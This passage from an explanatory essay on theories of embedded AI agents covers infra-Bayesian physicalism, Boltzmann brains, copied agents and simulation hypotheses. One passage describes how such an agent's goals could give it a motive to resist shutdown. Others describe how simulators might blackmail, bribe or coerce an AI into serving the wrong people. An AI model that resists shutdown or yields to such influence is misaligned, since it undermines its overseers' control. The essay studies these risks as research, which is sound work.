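Bridge rules also make absurd theories look plausible. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The claim that a constant of physics changes whenever this happens adds very little complexity to a theory about pixels, so the agent has to take it seriously. As a change to the laws of physics, the same claim would be extremely contrived, because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

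Kosoy and Appel's "physicalist" agent uses hypotheses that describe the universe as if from outside, with no bridge rules. The agent searches each one for its own program, in five steps.

1. **Physics and computation together.** Each hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, and connects the two. If a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, the agent may know neither the result nor what will be on the screen, but it knows that they will match.

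2. **Sets of probabilities.** Where the agent has no basis for a single probability, it keeps a whole set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part. It lets the agent be completely undecided about what a program will output, which the next step requires. If the agent treated every output as settled, as it does for 2 + 2, the theory would count every program as always running.

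3. **The bridge transform.** This operation works out which programs the universe runs. For a program that outputs 0 or 1, it compares what the physical world would be like in each case. If there is no difference, the universe need not be running the program. If the two cases have no physical state in common, it certainly is. Suppose a lamp is red with 90% probability if the output is 0 and with 30% if it is 1, and is otherwise green. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for red and 0.1 for green, so the chance that the universe is *not* running the program is at most 40%.

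4. **Finding oneself.** To learn whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers its own source code with "red room" as the input. It supposes first that the code raises its left hand and then that it raises its right. If the physical world would differ, the hypothesis implies that the agent exists somewhere and sees a red room.

5. **Choosing a policy.** The agent picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. It takes responsibility for an action only if the memories behind it are continuous, meaning that the universe has also run its program on every earlier stage of the same history. If someone starts a copy with invented memories, the agent treats whatever that copy does as an outside event. Kosoy and Appel impose this condition because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

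### What physicalism does in the three cases

Kosoy and Appel don't discuss Boltzmann brains, but their rules suggest an answer. If a universe contains only a few fluctuations, those with invented memories fail the continuity condition. If a universe lasts long enough, fluctuations will run the agent's program on every possible history, including the earlier stages, so the condition excludes nothing. However, Kosoy and Appel note that a hypothesis with too many copies typically has little influence on the agent's choice, because everything happens whatever the agent does. The agent would therefore make its backup for the sake of universes in which a backup makes a difference, without having to decide that the Boltzmann brain cosmology is false.

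The theory handles the doubling case less well. Kosoy told Filan that for a physicalist, "there's no such thing as number of copies". There is no clear boundary between two servers running a program in one room and a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. On her view, a universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't. Simulators then gain nothing by running a million identical copies, but the doubling agent also loses its accurate 50% probability of having started within the last hour. After ten doublings, 512 instances will find that they started within the last hour and one will find that it is the original, yet if their data are otherwise the same, the theory counts each finding once.

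One loss function that Kosoy and Appel construct for a selfish agent counts only the best-off copy, which can lead to bad bets. Suppose each of 1,024 instances can pay 50p for a ticket that is worth £1 if it is the original. If they all buy, the original gains 50p and the other 1,023 lose £511.50 between them. The agent still buys, because only the original's gain counts. Kosoy and Appel call the definition somewhat arbitrary, and a designer could choose another.

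Kosoy and Appel claim only partial success against simulators. In the interview, Kosoy supposes that a simpler bridge rule might make the simulators' hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, and so 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely. Without bridge rules, that advantage disappears, and simulation hypotheses are still possible but no longer overwhelming. Kosoy and Appel expect that "consensus" algorithms, which act only when all the leading hypotheses agree, could then protect the agent. Such an algorithm will consult the true hypothesis if it has a tenth of the total weight. To include a true hypothesis with only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight, the agent would have to consult so many others that it would hardly ever find agreement.

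Kosoy also conjectures that physicalists in the same universe would come to agree, because none of them privileges its own viewpoint. Proving this would be valuable, since Matolcsi's oracle and farmer couldn't settle their disagreement by sharing evidence. But physicalism may give simulators a new way to influence an agent. A physicalist agent doesn't distinguish a thing from a simulation of it, so if it values happy people, simulators could reward it by simulating some, which would take few resources.

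### An agent that can't object to a program

The theory's strangest consequence is that the agent can never prefer that a program not run, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. A more detailed description of the universe might always reveal more programs, so the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that any program it dislikes is already running, so it has no reason to try to prevent it.

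Suppose an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green one. No universe can rank above one in which it sees both, or below one in which it sees neither. More generally, for agents of this kind, the destruction of the universe is the worst outcome, and adding a separate world never makes things worse, however much suffering that world contains. A selfish agent of this kind would treat its own death as the worst outcome, which gives it a motive to resist being shut down. The doubling agent would never regard another copy as harmful in itself.

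Kosoy and Appel offer several responses, including that humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism is flawed, and that one should accept the result. They also argue that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goals would go wrong mainly when choosing between total destruction and something even worse. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the monotonicity requirement.

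The 2021 theory is also unfinished. It assumes finitely many physical states and a finite time horizon, so it starts with a cutoff and doesn't explain how to do without one. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that a physicalist agent learns faster than an ordinary one, and they left the choice of a simplicity prior for later work.

### A prior without simulators

A more direct approach is to exclude simulation hypotheses from the prior. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy proposes the name "metacosmology" for the study of which simple laws produce universes with intelligent life, what their inhabitants would want and what resources they would have. Someone who knew enough metacosmology might be able to build such an "atheist prior", though she warns that this could be very difficult in practice. This prior would extend Srednicki and Hartle's idea by assigning zero weight to every simulated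 location.

Even defining what to exclude is hard. No label marks which programs in a universal prior are simulations. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever produce intelligent beings, just as none can determine whether it will stop. A filter against hypotheses in which intelligent beings select the agent's data would also exclude the true hypothesis, because the agent's own engineers decide where to point its camera and what to type.

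Engineers also test their systems in simulations, and an agent with an atheist prior could never learn that it was in one. That mistake would often be safe, because the agent would act as if the people affected were real. But it would have to invent increasingly strange explanations for obvious signs of a test.

Designers could instead penalise every hypothesis they recognise as a simulation. A 200-bit penalty would more than cancel a 100-bit advantage. But it would not apply to simulations they fail to recognise, and simulators who knew the rule would choose those. The filter therefore has to catch nearly every simulation hypothesis, even as simulators adapt to it, whereas a filter against Boltzmann brains could miss a few strange cases without anyone exploiting them.

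Kosoy adds that metacosmology might be dangerous to know. People who studied it would need to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from potential simulators.

### Refusing to respond

An agent can make the same commitment without a perfect filter. It can believe that simulators exist, and even that it is probably in a simulation, as long as the belief doesn't change what it does. Suppose a simulation takes 1 unit of resources to run and gains its owners a million units if the agent gives in. It is worth running if the chance of success is greater than one in a million, so the agent must refuse extremely reliably. If it does, simulators who predict the agent accurately will see that they have nothing to gain. Their ability to adapt then helps the agent, which isn't true of any repair in the table.

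The commitment can't stop simulators who have other reasons to run the agent, or who predict it badly. It also has to cover promises, since simulators could describe almost any threat as the loss of a reward.

A stricter policy would prevent the AI from thinking about simulators at all. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016), Yudkowsky warns that such influence would put designers in a security contest with a superintelligence, which they should avoid if at all possible. This influence, which he calls probable environment hacking, depends on the local AI trying to model distant superintelligences, so an AI that never does so is safe from it. Matolcsi's oracle would have given better advice if it had never tried to estimate what simulators want. The restriction would be hard to enforce on a system that does research in cosmology or decision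 theory, where simulators come up naturally.

Ignoring threats is also not enough if the AI's goals refer to the causes of its data. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that identifies its programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it is supposed to serve them and thinks it is probably simulated, it will conclude that the most likely cause is a simulator. It could then serve the wrong people even if it refused every bribe.

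Bostrom, in *AI creation and the cosmic host*, opposes such indifference. He thinks human civilisation is most likely part of a cosmos dominated at the largest scale by a "cosmic host", which might include simulators, other superintelligences or divine beings. He compares disregard for this host to selfishness or arrogance, and suggests that humility may be more appropriate. An agent could perhaps respect norms that many civilisations share and still refuse demands directed at it alone, but it could only tell them apart by speculation.

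Another reason some people want AI systems to take simulators seriously is the hope that simulation arguments could persuade a hostile AI to leave humanity alive. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, has argued that decision theory won't save us this way. An AI that reliably ignored simulators would also be immune to this attempt.

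### Universal induction for agents inside the world

Researchers have also tried to repair universal induction by putting the agent inside its own hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter showed that the most direct version can fail to learn a trivial pattern. They also review other attempts, including an earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that reduces the agent to a collection of bits inside the computation that produces the universe. This proposal seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

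Wyeth and Hutter prefer agents with a reflective oracle partly because a program can approximate one such oracle. An agent could start with a rough answer and improve it as it kept computing. But the ideal agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what the theory implies for a system that improves itself. They leave infra-Bayesian physicalism outside the scope of their paper.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Its guarantees require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the real universe, with the agent in it. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The paper also proves that a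 prior based on program length favours universes containing similar agents, because one description can cover several of them.

These results apply to the doubling agent when its instances have to coordinate. If all 1,024 must decide separately whether to stop copying, each can treat its own decision as good evidence of what the others will decide. To handle Boltzmann brains, the agent can rely on the universal prior's preference for orderly continuations, though the same limits apply as before.

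The theory offers less protection against simulators. It requires hypotheses to include the agent, and a universe in which simulators run the agent meets that requirement because it contains the agent and its actions. Reasoning from similarity may also give simulators another way to influence the agent. Kosoy described to Filan how two agents in separate universes might strike a bargain without contact. One likes apples but lives where bananas grow better, and the other likes bananas but lives where apples grow better. Each grows the other's fruit because it expects the same in return. An agent that cooperates with its copies because they reason alike has some reason to accept this bargain too. A simulator could offer the same kind of deal, so the agent's designers would have to decide how far such reasoning should extend.
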